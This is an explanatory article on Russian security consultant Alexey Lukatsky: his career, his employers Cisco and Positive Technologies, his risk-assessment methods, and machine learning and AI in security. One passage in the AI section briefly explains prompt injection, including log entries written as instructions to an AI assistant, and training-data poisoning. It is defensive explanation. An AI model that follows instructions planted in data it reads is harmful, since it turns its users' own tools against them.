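# Alexey Lukatsky's Blog and Telegram Channel on AI and Security

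## The author, the blog, the channel and their readers

Alexey Lukatsky (born 1967) is a Russian consultant, lecturer and author on information security, the protection of computer systems and their data against theft, damage and interruption. He writes a blog, "Бизнес без опасности" (Business Without Danger), and a Telegram channel, "Пост Лукацкого" (Lukatsky's Post), both in Russian. He has worked in the field since well before artificial intelligence became a large part of it. In his talks and interviews he tends to discuss security from a manager's point of view, covering what an attack would cost, what the law requires and which defences are worth their price.

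The blog's title is a pun. It contains the Russian phrase "без опасности" ("without danger"), which sounds like a form of "безопасность" ("security"), so a listener can also hear the title as "the business of security".

### Career and public roles

Lukatsky graduated in 1996 from MIREA, a technical university in Moscow, with a degree in applied mathematics and a specialism in information protection, according to *Lukatsky, Alexey V*, a profile by PIR Center, a Moscow think tank that works on arms control and international security. In his 2024 slides, *Риски ИБ* (Information Security Risks), he claims more than 30 years in the field, which puts his start before his degree. He lists his occupations there as programmer, administrator, auditor, marketer, salesman, consultant, teacher, writer and populariser, and also lists five books and more than 30 courses.

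For part of that time he worked at Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, as a business consultant on information security. People with that title usually explain security to customers' managers rather than build products. Cisco described him as its cybersecurity expert in an undated Russian e-book, which includes his opinion that most Russian companies cannot yet properly judge how a security breach affects their business. He was still lecturing on that problem in 2024.

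Cisco announced its withdrawal from Russia in 2022. By about 2023, he held much the same post at Positive Technologies, a Moscow security company. Innopolis University, a technical university in Tatarstan, interviewed him in that role for a magazine issue on cybersecurity, Evseev, Isaev and colleagues' *Данные без опасности* (Data Without Danger). His 2024 slides give the same employer. PIR Center still lists him under Cisco, without dates, so its entry is out of date on this point and may be on others.

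The profile is nonetheless the fullest account of his public roles. PIR Center lists him as a member of a Central Bank of Russia working group on security requirements for the national payment system and of an advisory council on personal data at Roskomnadzor, the state regulator for communications and data protection. He also sits on technical committees that prepare Russian national standards, covering information protection, financial services and IT security methods. The information protection committee, Technical Committee 362, involves FSTEC, the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, which regulates the field in Russia. He takes part in expert reviews of legislation on information security and personal data. He joined a PIR Center working group on international information security and internet governance in 2012 and the centre's advisory board in 2014.

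Roles like these let a commentator see rules before his readers have to follow them, and give him some chance to change them. It is harder to establish how much Lukatsky has changed, because a committee seat is evidence only of access. Showing that he influenced the rules would require a draft that includes his amendments.

### Two formats

Blog articles and Telegram posts suit different kinds of writing. An article has no practical length limit and can include diagrams, tables and links. It also keeps a fixed address, so readers may find it through a search engine years later. This format suits an argument with several steps, such as a threat model, which describes who or what could harm an organisation, how, and with what result.

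A Telegram channel is a one-way feed in which the owner's posts arrive on subscribers' phones among their private messages. Telegram caps a plain text message at 4,096 characters, about two pages, which favours posts about one thing, such as a new attack, a draft regulation or a figure from a report. Subscribers can forward a post to other chats with the original channel's name attached, so people may see a short remark without the context that qualified it. A run of posts is therefore a better guide to what a channel's author thinks about a subject than a single post.

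Lukatsky lists the blog first among his credentials in his 2024 slides, ahead of his books and his job, and calls it a "project". He does not list the channel. Neither the slides, PIR Center nor the Innopolis interviewer gives a founding date or reader count for the blog.

### Who listens to him

The better evidence about his audience comes from the people who invite him to speak. Rusal, the Russian aluminium producer, hosts the slides of two of his talks from 2024, both for people who run security in a large company and have to answer to a board. One covered how to estimate security risks and where they fit among an organisation's other risks. In the other, *Управление уязвимостями* (Vulnerability Management), Lukatsky promised criteria for deciding which software flaws to repair first, and advice for cases where an update is impossible or difficult. He opened it with a joke that everybody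 knows how to play football, govern a country and do information security, then turned to the questions that every chief executive asks, beginning with "Are we protected?"

Innopolis University interviewed Lukatsky for a wider audience, asking which protective systems every company needs and what ordinary users should avoid doing online. He answered in plain terms that even a sole trader with one computer has something to protect. He said a petrol station should protect its coffee machine and coffee payments, because he thinks coffee makes the station most of its money.

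Both invitations are ambiguous evidence of the blog's standing, because either host might have wanted the author of Business Without Danger, a speaker from a leading supplier, or both. Evseev and colleagues ran three interviews in the issue, one each with people from the Russian security companies Positive Technologies, F.A.C.C.T. and Kaspersky, and printed Lukatsky's company under his name. Rusal is the sort of industrial firm that such companies sell to. The advisory roles are slightly better evidence, since PIR Center took him on while he was still working in the Russian office of an American company.

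Reach is different from influence. A subscriber count includes accounts that nobody opens any more, so Telegram's view counter is a closer measure of readership. Neither figure measures whether a security manager bought a different product or rewrote a policy after reading a post. Signs of that kind of influence would be a regulator adopting Lukatsky's wording, or practitioners citing his method when they explain their decisions.

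### Positive Technologies and the market he writes about

Positive Technologies was founded in 2002 and has traded on the Moscow Exchange since 2021. It makes security software, investigates attacks and runs a large annual conference. Lukatsky comments on a market in which his employer competes, and much of his advice has some bearing on what the company sells.

The United States sanctioned the company in 2021. In *Hacking and Firewalls Under Siege* (2025), a study for the American research organisation CNA, Justin Sherman notes that the US government and press reports have identified it as a contractor to Russian intelligence. It reportedly takes Western tools apart to learn how they work and turns software flaws into working attacks. Sherman adds that two Russian intelligence services, the FSB and the GRU, use the company's conference to recruit skilled hackers. Western sanctions have not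 stopped the company from growing. Its conference drew 10,000 people in person in 2022 and 55,000 in 2023, and its revenue reached a record in 2024. The allegations of intelligence work concern the company, and Sherman does not mention Lukatsky in his summary of the study. But they matter when reading a consultant who works there, especially on state-backed hacking, where his employer is a party to the dispute.

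Lukatsky is open about working for Positive Technologies. He names the company on the second of his Rusal slides and gives a company email address on the last. In between, he recommends an approach to risk that he presents as the company's own, introducing its central term with "we call them", and suggests a company product, PT Carbon, for checking that systems stay securely configured. He does not repeat the disclosure at that point, but a listener who remembers the opening can give the advice less weight.

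He does criticise his own side of the market. In the interview Evseev and colleagues published, he said that Russian products cover nearly every important niche and match foreign ones technically, but that most Russian vendors have a serious problem with ease of use. He attributed this to vendors designing for the regulators, who set no requirements for usability or the quality of technical support. He expected the quality of Russian products to fall sharply unless the companies changed course and competed abroad. He named no company, so the remark did his employer little harm, but he did not exempt his employer either.

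He said that security in Russia depends on regulators' demands, which are sometimes excessive or set without regard to what a particular organisation does. He gave the example of the law on personal data. By his figures, an average company spent between 12 million and 60 million roubles on compliance, while the fine for a leak was 60,000 roubles, so even the cheapest compliance cost 200 times the fine. In Europe, he put the average cost of compliance at 1.3 million euros and the possible fines at tens of millions, so complying cost far less than a large fine. He helps to review such rules, yet he was telling a general audience that, on these figures, a Russian company was better off ignoring one of them. The comparison leaves out what a leak costs a company in lost customers and repairs, and Russia has raised its fines steeply since then.

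His advice on spending went partly against his employer's interest. He said that correct basic settings deal with up to 90% of all threats: automatic updates, a second proof of identity at login, and a network divided into segments so that an intruder cannot move freely. Only 5 to 10% of protection, he said, comes from buying "expensive toys". He gave no source for these percentages, which seem more like a practitioner's rule of thumb than a measurement. He then listed products that a company ought to have anyway. One was a web application firewall, which Positive Technologies sells and which he called mandatory for any company with a website. The advice may be sound, and plenty of consultants with nothing to sell would give it too, but a reader should keep his employer in mind here.

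### What "AI security" covers

AI has become more important to Positive Technologies' business. After a company conference in October 2026, *Что мы представили на Positive Security Day*, a post on its investor blog, Positive Investing, described AI as changing the whole security industry and the company's entire product range. Denis Baranov, the chief executive, told the audience that the IT industry was facing its first truly disruptive technology in half a century. These statements reflect the company's position, not necessarily Lukatsky's.

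Machine learning is software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by hand. To build a detector of fraudulent websites, for example, engineers collect many addresses known to be legitimate or fraudulent and describe each one by features such as its age, its spelling and where it is hosted. A program then adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the known ones as often as possible, and the engineers test it on addresses it was not trained on. The detector estimates the probability that a site is fraudulent, so it will miss some fraudulent sites and block some legitimate ones, and whoever runs it has to decide which kind of error is more acceptable.

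Generative AI refers to models that produce text, code, images or speech on request. They have been in wide public use since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most are built with machine learning. Older security tools sorted existing material, whereas a generative model creates new material, such as a convincing fake letter from a bank. An AI agent uses such a model and software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. It can run a program, read the output and decide what to try next.

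"AI security" is a loose label for three different subjects, and a sentence that is true of one can easily be false of another.

Criminals can use AI to write fraudulent messages in fluent Russian, imitate a manager's voice on the phone or help with malicious code. In his 2024 slides Lukatsky mentions a faked call to a Moscow advertising executive's personal accountant, which cost 200,000 euros. AI agents can run the whole sequence of an attack as well as its separate steps. In November 2026 the incident response team at Positive Technologies, which sells protection against such attacks, announced its first investigation of an attack that AI agents had carried out from start to finish, according to CNews' *Positive Technologies впервые расследовала кибератаку, полностью реализованную ИИ-агентами* (2026).

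**Defenders using AI.** Machine learning has its longest record in defence. Lukatsky's example in the Innopolis interview was phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to steal passwords. He said hundreds of thousands of malicious domains appear every quarter, too many for anyone to recognise unaided. Technology also misses some, but it greatly reduces the chance of falling for phishing. Asked when machine learning might change security more thoroughly, he guessed two or three years in some niches and about five in others, provided that legislators did not restrict the research or its use. Generative models have since made possible assistants that do routine work for analysts. Positive Technologies introduced its first, PT Naira, in June 2026, as CNews reported in *Positive Technologies разработала своего первого ИИ-помощника* (2026).

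Evseev and colleagues report that organisations that made wide use of AI in their defences in 2022 lost on average 1.76 million dollars less to data breaches and needed 108 fewer days to find and contain them. Companies that can afford extensive AI probably also have more staff and better-maintained systems, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of AI.

AI models have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. An attacker who can add false examples to a model's training data can cause it to miss a particular kind of fraud. An attacker who can only send it inputs may find small changes that alter its output. Models that read text are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Lukatsky touched on this subject in the interview when he listed artificial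 intelligence, along with blockchain and virtual reality, among the new technologies whose threats security specialists must take into account.

The same product can fall under more than one of these headings. An assistant that reads security logs helps the defender, but attackers can write into those logs, for example by trying to sign in with a user name that is an instruction to the model. A company that installs such an assistant therefore has to protect it too.

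## Threats and machine learning before generative AI

In April 2016, while working at Cisco, Lukatsky taught a master class on threat modelling in which he defined information security as the protection of stakeholders' interests. Stakeholders are the people and bodies with something to lose, such as owners, managers, staff, customers, business partners and the state. Textbooks more often define security by three properties of data: confidentiality (only the right people can read it), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (people can access it when they need it).

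The choice of definition affects what an analyst counts as a threat. If a small wholesaler's website goes down overnight, its data is unavailable, but the owner may lose nothing because nobody orders at night. The same failure at a hospital could delay treatment. An analyst using the textbook definition would record both failures as the same kind of event. Under Lukatsky's definition, the analyst must first find out whose interests suffer and how badly.

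In the master class, Lukatsky first advised companies to decide what counts as a threat to them. FSTEC has kept a public catalogue of threats online since 2015, and a company can produce a respectable-looking threat model by copying entries from it. Such a model may satisfy an inspector but omit an event that would close the business.

A weakness of the definition is that protecting "stakeholders' interests" does not settle whose interest comes first when stakeholders disagree. A bank's customers want to make payments quickly, its fraud department wants to hold suspicious ones, and the state may want records that customers would prefer the bank not to keep. Somebody with authority over the budget has to decide, so threat modelling under this definition needs to involve senior managers as well as engineers.

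### What to protect, and at whose demand

Lukatsky returned to these preliminary questions on 22 March 2018 in his talk *Принцип Парето в информационной безопасности* (The Pareto Principle in Information Security) at RusCrypto, a Russian conference on cryptography and security. The Pareto principle is a rule of thumb that a small share of causes produces most of the effects, often stated as 20% of causes producing 80% of effects. Lukatsky began with a current case in which hackers had stolen more than 10% of all the money raised through initial coin offerings, where start-ups sell newly created digital tokens to investors. He then asked whether an organisation needs information security at all, what it is protecting, at whose demand, from what and why.

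The question about demand is the strongest link between this talk and the master class. A company may protect customer records because customers would leave after a leak, which calls for measures that prevent leaks, or because a regulator requires it, which calls for measures that an inspector can check.

Lukatsky gave fear, compliance with rules, and economics as the three reasons organisations think about security. He called fear the most popular way of "selling" security and said it came from real incidents, mythical threats and the results of audits. He argued that fear does not always work in an economic crisis, because managers then have more pressing risks, including devaluation, swings in the exchange rate, a lack of credit, redundancies and budget cuts. Russian companies had been through most of these after 2014. This is also why a security department should want a threat model tied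 to the company's own losses. A manager who is cutting staff can dismiss a general warning about hackers more easily than an estimate of what a day without deliveries would cost.

The Pareto principle is a riskier guide. A few measures remove most of the danger only if the attacks they stop account for most of the damage as well as most of the incidents. Suppose a company faces 100 attacks, of which 90 would cost it one million roubles each and 10 would cost 50 million each. Cheap basic measures that stop all 90 smaller attacks cut the number of incidents by 90%, but they reduce the total loss by only about 15%, from 590 million roubles to 500 million. The principle also holds only if attackers keep to their old methods. Once most companies have closed the easy routes, attackers focus more on the remaining ones.

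Basic measures are still worth buying, since they are cheap and the smaller attacks do happen. But a company cannot choose its 20% from general statistics. It has to know which events would hurt it most, which is what the 2016 advice was meant to establish. The risk matrix in Lukatsky's 2024 slides then ranks those events by estimated likelihood and damage.

### Tracing the routes of an attack

Once an organisation knows what it fears, it has to work out how an attacker could cause it. The 2016 method included listing the entry points, and Lukatsky did this in more detail in a later deck on attacks against industrial systems. Factories and power companies usually separate the office network, with its email and accounts, from the network that controls machinery. An attacker who wants to stop a turbine therefore has to get into the office network and then cross to the control network.

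Lukatsky (2021) listed several routes for that crossing, including trusted connections between the two networks, access for equipment makers, remote access for staff, and backups and other copying jobs. He also listed system management traffic, such as software updates and monitoring, and the servers that store historical readings from the machinery, which office staff often consult. The rest of his list was dial-up lines, Wi-Fi, websites that attackers have infected because their victims visit them, deception of employees, components with hidden functions, USB sticks, and "perhaps something else".

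Most of these routes exist because somebody needs them for work. For example, a pump supplier may be able to connect to a plant from outside to diagnose faults. The plant's owner fears a pump stopping during production, which would reduce revenue and could endanger workers. An attacker can steal a password from one of the supplier's engineers, connect as that engineer and command the pump to stop. Once the analyst has written this route down, the possible defences are fairly clear. The plant can open the connection only when it has asked for a repair, require a second proof of identity, and let the supplier read measurements but not send commands. A firewall between the office and the machinery would do little to stop this attack if its rules let the supplier through.

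Lukatsky tied his list to known cases, among them Stuxnet, Havex, BlackEnergy 3, WannaCry and Nyetya, Cisco's name for NotPetya. These cases show how varied the routes are. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, could travel on USB sticks into a network with no internet connection. The attackers behind Havex planted it in software that customers downloaded from industrial suppliers' websites. The attackers who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 emailed BlackEnergy 3 to the power companies' offices to get in, then used employees' remote access to reach the control systems. NotPetya arrived in 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program.

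A list drawn from past attacks will always lag behind attackers' current methods, which is presumably why he left its last entry open. The list also tends to grow. A plant with 11 routes and 20 systems has up to 220 combinations to examine, more than most security teams have time for. Starting from the feared event keeps the work manageable, because the analyst can trace backwards from the pump and ignore routes that never reach it.

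Lukatsky also advised starting threat modelling early. Andrey Moiseev of the software developer InfoTeCS, another Russian security company, gave practical reasons for this in *Адаптация подхода S.T.R.I.D.E. для моделирования угроз* (Adapting the STRIDE Approach to Threat Modelling). He placed the work at the design stage, before programmers write the code, because it can then find security problems in advance, identify the least protected modules and reduce the cost of testing. STRIDE is a checklist from Microsoft whose letters stand for spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A developer asks which of the six could happen to each part of a design.

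STRIDE suits a company that makes software, because it knows the design in detail but usually cannot know who will install the product. Lukatsky's approach suits the organisation that installs the software, which knows what it could lose but seldom sees inside the products. An industrial company could reasonably expect its suppliers to have used STRIDE while it uses Lukatsky's approach itself.

### Detecting attacks in encrypted traffic

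Threat modelling tells a company where to look for an intruder, but not how to recognise one. Lukatsky spoke about detection on a national scale in 2013, in *Международный опыт построения глобальных систем обнаружения и предупреждения компьютерных атак* (International Experience in Building Global Systems for Detecting and Preventing Computer Attacks). The talk was prompted by presidential decree No. 31с, which ordered a state system for this purpose. Lukatsky listed the system's main tasks as forecasting the state of information security, getting the owners of information resources to work with telecoms operators and licensed security firms, checking how well critical infrastructure was protected, and finding the causes of incidents. A system of this kind collects far more records than people can read, so it needs software to pick out the suspicious ones.

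By 2018 he was presenting Cisco's research into a more specific use of machine learning, finding malware in encrypted traffic. Encryption hides the contents of a connection from eavesdroppers, but also from a company's own security staff. In *Encrypted Traffic Analytics*, his Cisco colleagues Vladimir Ilibman and Pavel Rodionov (2018) showed customers a chart of malware's growing use of encryption, starting from 19% in November 2016. They explained that attackers used it to hide the channels they use to send orders to infected machines. Lukatsky's slides had the same chart, so on this subject he was passing on his employer's research and its sales case.

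Another colleague, Ruslan Ivanov, had explained the research to a RusCrypto audience a year earlier. In *Обнаружение вредоносного кода в зашифрованном с помощью TLS трафике (без дешифровки)* (Detecting Malicious Code in TLS-Encrypted Traffic Without Decryption), Ivanov (2017) said that established methods of statistical and behavioural analysis can find such malware and identify its type without breaking the encryption. TLS is the protocol that protects most web traffic. Blake Anderson, a specialist in machine learning, and David McGrew did the research.

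The method relies on what encryption leaves visible. Before encryption begins, the computer that opens the connection sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and malware often sends a different list from an ordinary browser. Packet sizes and the gaps between packets are also visible. A person reading a web page produces irregular bursts of mostly incoming traffic, while an infected machine waiting for commands may send a short message every few minutes. Engineers train a model on recorded traffic from known malware and from normal use to tell the two apart.

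This argument is attractive because the alternative is to decrypt everything employees send, including their banking and medical correspondence, but it depends on two conditions.

One requirement is a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose a large company has 10 million connections a day, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector catches 95 of those. If it also wrongly flags one harmless connection in 1,000, it produces about 10,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Checking all the alarms at five minutes each would take analysts about 840 hours a day. A second detector that catches the same 95 but wrongly flags only one harmless connection in 100,000 would produce about 100 false alarms a day, so roughly half its alarms would be real. Although both detectors could be advertised as more than 99% accurate, only the second would save the analysts any work.

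The method also depends on malware traffic continuing to look different from ordinary traffic. Attackers can make their malware copy a browser's list of encryption methods and send messages at irregular intervals. Protocol changes can also remove useful clues. TLS 1.3, published in August 2018, encrypts the server's certificate, which earlier versions sent in the open. Imitation takes effort and may slow attackers down, so the method can still be worth using. But a detector's results on past malware are weak evidence of how well it will work against attackers who know it is in use.

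### Vendors' claims and attacks on the models

Before Lukatsky took up the subject, other researchers in the region had raised the problem of adversaries who adapt. At a conference in Baku in February 2016, two months before his master class, Yadigar Imamverdiyev and Lyudmila Sukhostat reviewed machine-learning methods for detecting anomalies and discussed learning in a hostile environment. They covered classification, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, and clustering, in which it groups similar records without labels. An attacker can exploit either method. For instance, if a system keeps updating its model of normal behaviour, an intruder can copy slightly more data each week until a large theft looks normal.

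*Атаки на искусственный интеллект* (Attacks on Artificial Intelligence), a white paper by Kaspersky researchers Alexander Chistyakov and Alexey Andreev, is about protecting the machine learning inside security products. It also criticises how the industry marketed machine learning. According to the paper, machine learning was supposed to justify the inflated expectations left by the earlier "big data" boom, and makers of "next-generation" products used the fashion to declare that traditional antivirus was dead and that AI would replace it. Kaspersky built its business on antivirus, so it had a reason to resist that claim, but the objection is still valid because a model that an attacker can mislead needs other defences around it.

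Cisco, Lukatsky's employer, took a similar position in its marketing. It complained that many companies were advertising their machine learning, which it called "a method, not an outcome". In the same post, Cisco mentioned its decades of experience with the technique and its more than 20 PhDs in the field, but these are also facts about method. A customer would learn more from the number of attacks missed and false alarms raised on a network like its own.

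Lukatsky came closer to applying that standard to blockchain, another heavily promoted technology of the time. Lukatsky (2018) explained what individual products did and where they fell short. Acronis Notary, for example, computes a digital fingerprint of each file a customer uploads and records it in the Ethereum blockchain, so that anyone can later check whether the file has changed. He observed that decentralised storage takes only small pieces of data, up to a few megabytes in a block, and often obliges users to change how they share information. A buyer could use such a description to decide whether the product addresses a threat the company faces.

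Such descriptions were harder to write for machine learning. In *Machine learning use cases in cybersecurity*, Avdoshin, Lazarenko and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that good uses for it in security were difficult to find, and warned that attackers could use it too. Three of the five worked at Group-IB, which sold security products, and this makes the admission more persuasive. Russian-language security circles were thus discussing three subjects several years before ChatGPT: criminals' use of AI, as in this warning; defenders' use of it, as in Cisco's traffic analysis; and attacks on the models themselves, as in the papers from Baku and Kaspersky.

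## AI in his writing since ChatGPT

Lukatsky's 2024 talk on estimating security risks mentions AI once in 48 slides, in a line about a fraudulent phone call. The account below is based on that talk, not on his blog or channel posts, so it cannot show how often he has written about AI since November 2022 or how he first reacted to ChatGPT. But the talk explains his general method at length, so it is possible to work out where AI poses problems for that method.

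### The faked call

Towards the end of the talk, Lukatsky asks whether a cyberattack can cause a disaster for a business. His five Russian examples include a February 2015 attack on the trading system of Energobank, a bank in Kazan, during which the rouble exchange rate swung by more than 15% within 14 minutes. The bank lost 244 million roubles, or 500 million by other estimates. That year thieves also stole several hundred million roubles from a bank's cash machines. In another case, somebody changed a recipe at a food plant in central Russia and poisoned people. In 2022 a Russian region lost electricity for four hours.

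In the remaining case, the advertising executive's accountant received a call that Lukatsky describes as a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person's voice or appearance. The loss was roughly 20 million roubles at 2024 exchange rates, less than a tenth of the lower figure for Energobank. Because the accountant was a personal one, the money may have been the executive's own, in which case the advertising agency lost nothing.

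Lukatsky does not name the agency or give a date, so the case is hard to check. It is also hard to prove that a caller used AI, because few people record their calls and a good mimic on a poor line can fool an accountant too. Whether the voice is synthetic or human hardly matters for the defence, since ringing back on a known number and requiring a colleague's approval for large transfers each work equally well against both.

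In this example, a criminal uses AI as a tool. Lukatsky does not discuss flaws in a company's own AI systems or people losing control of AI, and neither has an obvious place in a talk about putting a price on corporate risks.

### Adding where the formula multiplies

Lukatsky begins with the standard definition of risk as probability times damage. He then shows a risk matrix under a heading about how people "usually" measure security risks. The matrix has five grades of likelihood and five of damage, with a number in each cell. If the grades are ranked from 1 to 5, every number is the sum of the two ranks, not their product. The table gives his number first and the product in brackets.

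| Damage | Almost unrealistic (1) | Unlikely (2) | Possible (3) | Likely (4) | Very likely (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (5) | 6 (5) | 7 (10) | 8 (15) | 9 (20) | 10 (25) |
| Significant (4) | 5 (4) | 6 (8) | 7 (12) | 8 (16) | 9 (20) |
| Moderate (3) | 4 (3) | 5 (6) | 6 (9) | 7 (12) | 8 (15) |
| Minor (2) | 3 (2) | 4 (4) | 5 (6) | 6 (8) | 7 (10) |
| Negligible (1) | 2 (1) | 3 (2) | 4 (3) | 5 (4) | 6 (5) |

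The company accepts a risk that scores 2 or 3, monitors one at 4 or 5, manages one at 6, and avoids or resolves one at 7. It must act immediately on any risk that scores 8 or higher.

When the ranks are added, a possible event with moderate damage scores 3 + 3 = 6 and an almost unrealistic catastrophe scores 5 + 1 = 6, so the company would treat the two alike. Multiplying the ranks gives 9 and 5. The choice between adding and multiplying can even reverse the order of two risks. The almost unrealistic catastrophe ranks above an unlikely event with moderate damage when the ranks are added (6 to 5), but below it when they are multiplied (5 to 6).

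Multiplying the ranks is no more correct, because ranks give only an order. A catastrophe with rank 5 may do 10,000 times as much damage as a negligible event with rank 1, and not five times as much. Adding, on the other hand, is legitimate when the ranks are logarithms, which means that each step up a scale multiplies the real quantity by a fixed factor. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

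log(probability × damage) = log(probability) + log(damage)

Suppose the five grades of damage stand for losses of 100,000, 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion roubles, and the five grades of likelihood stand for once in 1,000 years, once in 100 years, once in 10 years, once a year and 10 times a year. The moderate, possible event then costs 10 million roubles once in 10 years, an average of 1 million a year. The almost unrealistic catastrophe costs 1 billion once in 1,000 years, which is also an average of 1 million a year. Their equal scores are therefore correct, and each extra point means 10 times the expected loss.

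The two scales also have to rise by the same multiple at each step. If damage still rises tenfold but likelihood only doubles, from 5% a year to 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, the moderate event and the catastrophe both still score 6, even though the first costs an average of 2 million roubles a year and the second 50 million. Lukatsky's grid labels its axes with words, not quantities, so nobody can tell whether its sums are sound. He notes that an assessment may use three or more factors, and the scale for each added factor would have to meet the same condition.

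He also criticises the matrix, but for other reasons, and he does not mention the addition. He calls it the "traffic light" method, after its red, yellow and green ratings, and most of his objections concern the people who fill it in. The result depends on the experts' skill and on how far others trust them. There are often too few experts, interested parties can influence them, and people have predictable biases in judging risk. For example, a security manager who has just read about a deepfake fraud will probably rate that danger higher than past losses justify. He adds that the method cannot assess rare events. He remarks, beside an example from the Moscow exchange MICEX, that a three-level scale is not a quantitative assessment, and he asks his audience whether their "high" risk is the same as the finance director's.

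Putting quantities on the axes would answer that question and solve the arithmetical problem. If both departments agree that "significant" means about 100 million roubles, they are at least using the same scale, and anyone can check whether its steps are even. Lukatsky does not propose this. He says the traffic light works well enough for a first assessment inside the security department, but looks for a different method to present to the board.

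### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

Lukatsky spends much of the talk arguing that companies cannot quantify the probability of a serious attack. He says probability theory applies to events that are random, independent, identically distributed (each subject to the same odds) and numerous enough to form a representative sample. Mass phishing comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but a planned attack on one factory does not, because the attacker chooses the moment and learns from failed attempts.

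A company can also collect its own statistics over several years, which he calls one of the effective methods as long as the environment does not change. AI makes that condition harder to meet. Positive Investing reported in October 2026 that Positive Technologies' cloud service for protecting web applications had recorded 31 million events with signs of AI use in the third quarter, up from 19 million. It also reported that the share that were attempts to exploit a vulnerability had risen from 1.1% to 5.6%, which implies about eight times as many attempts. A forecast based on the average of the previous three years would miss such a rapid increase.

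Analysts can also calculate a probability from the structure of an attack, and Lukatsky lists fault trees, event trees and simulation as ways to do it. He mistakenly describes both kinds of tree as diagrams of consequences. An event tree runs forward from an event to its possible results, but a fault tree runs backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Working backwards like this resembles his 2016 advice to start from what the company fears.

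A fault tree accounts for AI better than past statistics do. Suppose a fraudulent call succeeds only if the voice is convincing and the accountant fails to ring back. If a human impostor is convincing in 5% of calls and the accountant forgets to ring back in 20%, the fraud succeeds in 1% of attempts, assuming the two are independent. A voice generator that is convincing in half of all calls raises this to 10%. Training that cuts the accountant's lapses to 2% brings it back to 1%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a fault tree separates the probability that AI has changed from the one the company can control.

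A company can also ask experts for their opinion or for a practical test. In a penetration test it hires specialists to break in, and in a bug bounty it pays outsiders who report flaws. Lukatsky objects that such tests are slow and expensive and cannot cover every risk. His objection about cost has probably weakened since 2024, because AI agents can now do a good deal of this work.

Some official methods avoid the difficulty by allowing only two values for a threat's probability. It is 1 if an attacker could carry out the threat with no protective measures in place, and 0 if not. Lukatsky finds this approach in FSTEC's method for assessing threats, in Cisco's SAFE architecture and in an FSB method for personal data. He accepts it for very common threats or for a small number of systems, but considers it too expensive for ordinary use.

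It is also a poor way to track AI's effect on attacks. An impostor could phone an accountant long before voice generators existed, so the value was already 1 and stays at 1 however easy imitation becomes. Lukatsky mentions another substitute for probability, attack potential, which in security evaluation usually means the time, skill, knowledge and equipment an attacker needs. An analyst using it would notice the change, because a voice generator reduces the skill required to almost nothing.

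He concludes that nobody can calculate a probability "even approximately" for rare events, events that have not happened yet, or threats that keep changing, or else that the work is slow and expensive and nobody needs the result. This goes too far, because companies seldom need an exact figure and a wide range is often enough for a decision. Suppose an attack would cost 100 million roubles and has a probability between 1% and 10% a year. The expected loss is then between 1 million and 10 million roubles a year. A measure that halves the risk for 300,000 roubles a year is worth buying at either end of the range, because it saves at least 500,000. A measure that costs 2 million is harder to judge. His pessimism is more useful in that case, since further analysis might take months and be out of date by the time it was finished.

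He does recommend one quantitative method, FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), to anyone not put off by these difficulties. FAIR breaks a risk down into how often losses occur and how large they are, and analysts normally enter ranges rather than single values, so it suits the kind of decision in the last example. He dismisses all the other methods as a waste of managers' time.

### Putting a price on the damage

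Lukatsky is nearly as doubtful about the other half of the formula. He gives the economic damage from an incident as

U = Up + A × Uk

where Up is the direct damage, Uk the indirect damage and A a discount coefficient that depends on how long the consequences last. If an attack costs 5 million roubles at once and a further 10 million in lost customers over the next few years, and A is 0.8, the damage is 13 million.

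The hard part is finding the inputs, which he illustrates with a company whose website has gone down. At the crudest level, the company knows only that the site is important, not why. A better estimate multiplies the time offline by the site's revenue. For a shop that takes 365 million roubles a year online, a day's failure would cost 1 million. A further refinement allows for the season, since a day in late December may bring in five times the usual revenue. The most careful estimates also use the sales cycle, the average purchase and the pattern of demand. They can be lower than the simple calculation as well as higher, because many customers will come back the next day.

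He then lists 25 other possible items, among them fines, ransom payments, court costs, higher insurance premiums, new staff and a fall in the share price. He warns that including them all can change the initial estimate by orders of magnitude. He still thinks companies have to estimate damage for some purposes, including insurance claims, financial reports and compensation to customers.

Information is harder to value than equipment because its owner usually still has it after a theft. Lukatsky distinguishes several sources of value. Information may help its owner make decisions, matter only to somebody else, or cause a loss if a competitor uses it. These distinctions would help with a problem he does not raise in the talk, employees pasting company documents into public chatbots. A draft tender costs nothing to replace, and pasting it causes a loss only if a rival learns the price and bids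 lower. With a customer list, the company may owe compensation and a fine even if nobody misuses the data. A rule based on the possible loss would distinguish between the two documents, which a ban on all chatbots does not.

### Events a company cannot accept

After arguing that security staff cannot reliably estimate probability or damage, Lukatsky describes how managers think about risk. He says a security director collects dangers from threat reports, the press, vendors' blogs and system logs without considering the harm to the business. A risk manager keeps a register with hundreds of entries, which is objective but takes very long to compile. A chief executive considers only catastrophes that the company cannot allow, and judges them quickly and subjectively.

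He sides with the chief executive and recommends starting from what Positive Technologies calls "unacceptable events", such as bankruptcy, the loss of a licence, a halt in production or an environmental disaster. Senior managers list these events themselves in a strategy session of two or three hours, usually arriving at six to eight. They set a threshold for each and name the people responsible. Technical staff then work out how an attacker could cause each event and which systems the attacker would have to reach. The process takes seven or eight weeks, including a survey of existing systems and requirements for the people who will do the work.

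Lukatsky was already telling companies in 2016 to decide what they feared before listing how attackers could get in, so the order of work is the same. The later version firmly assigns that decision to senior managers, limits the number of events and no longer tries to calculate their probability. Nothing in the talk suggests that AI prompted these changes. The reasons he gives are missing data, rare events and managers who distrust security staff, all of which were familiar before ChatGPT. His move from Cisco to Positive Technologies is a likelier influence, because the term and the catalogue of sample events come from his new employer.

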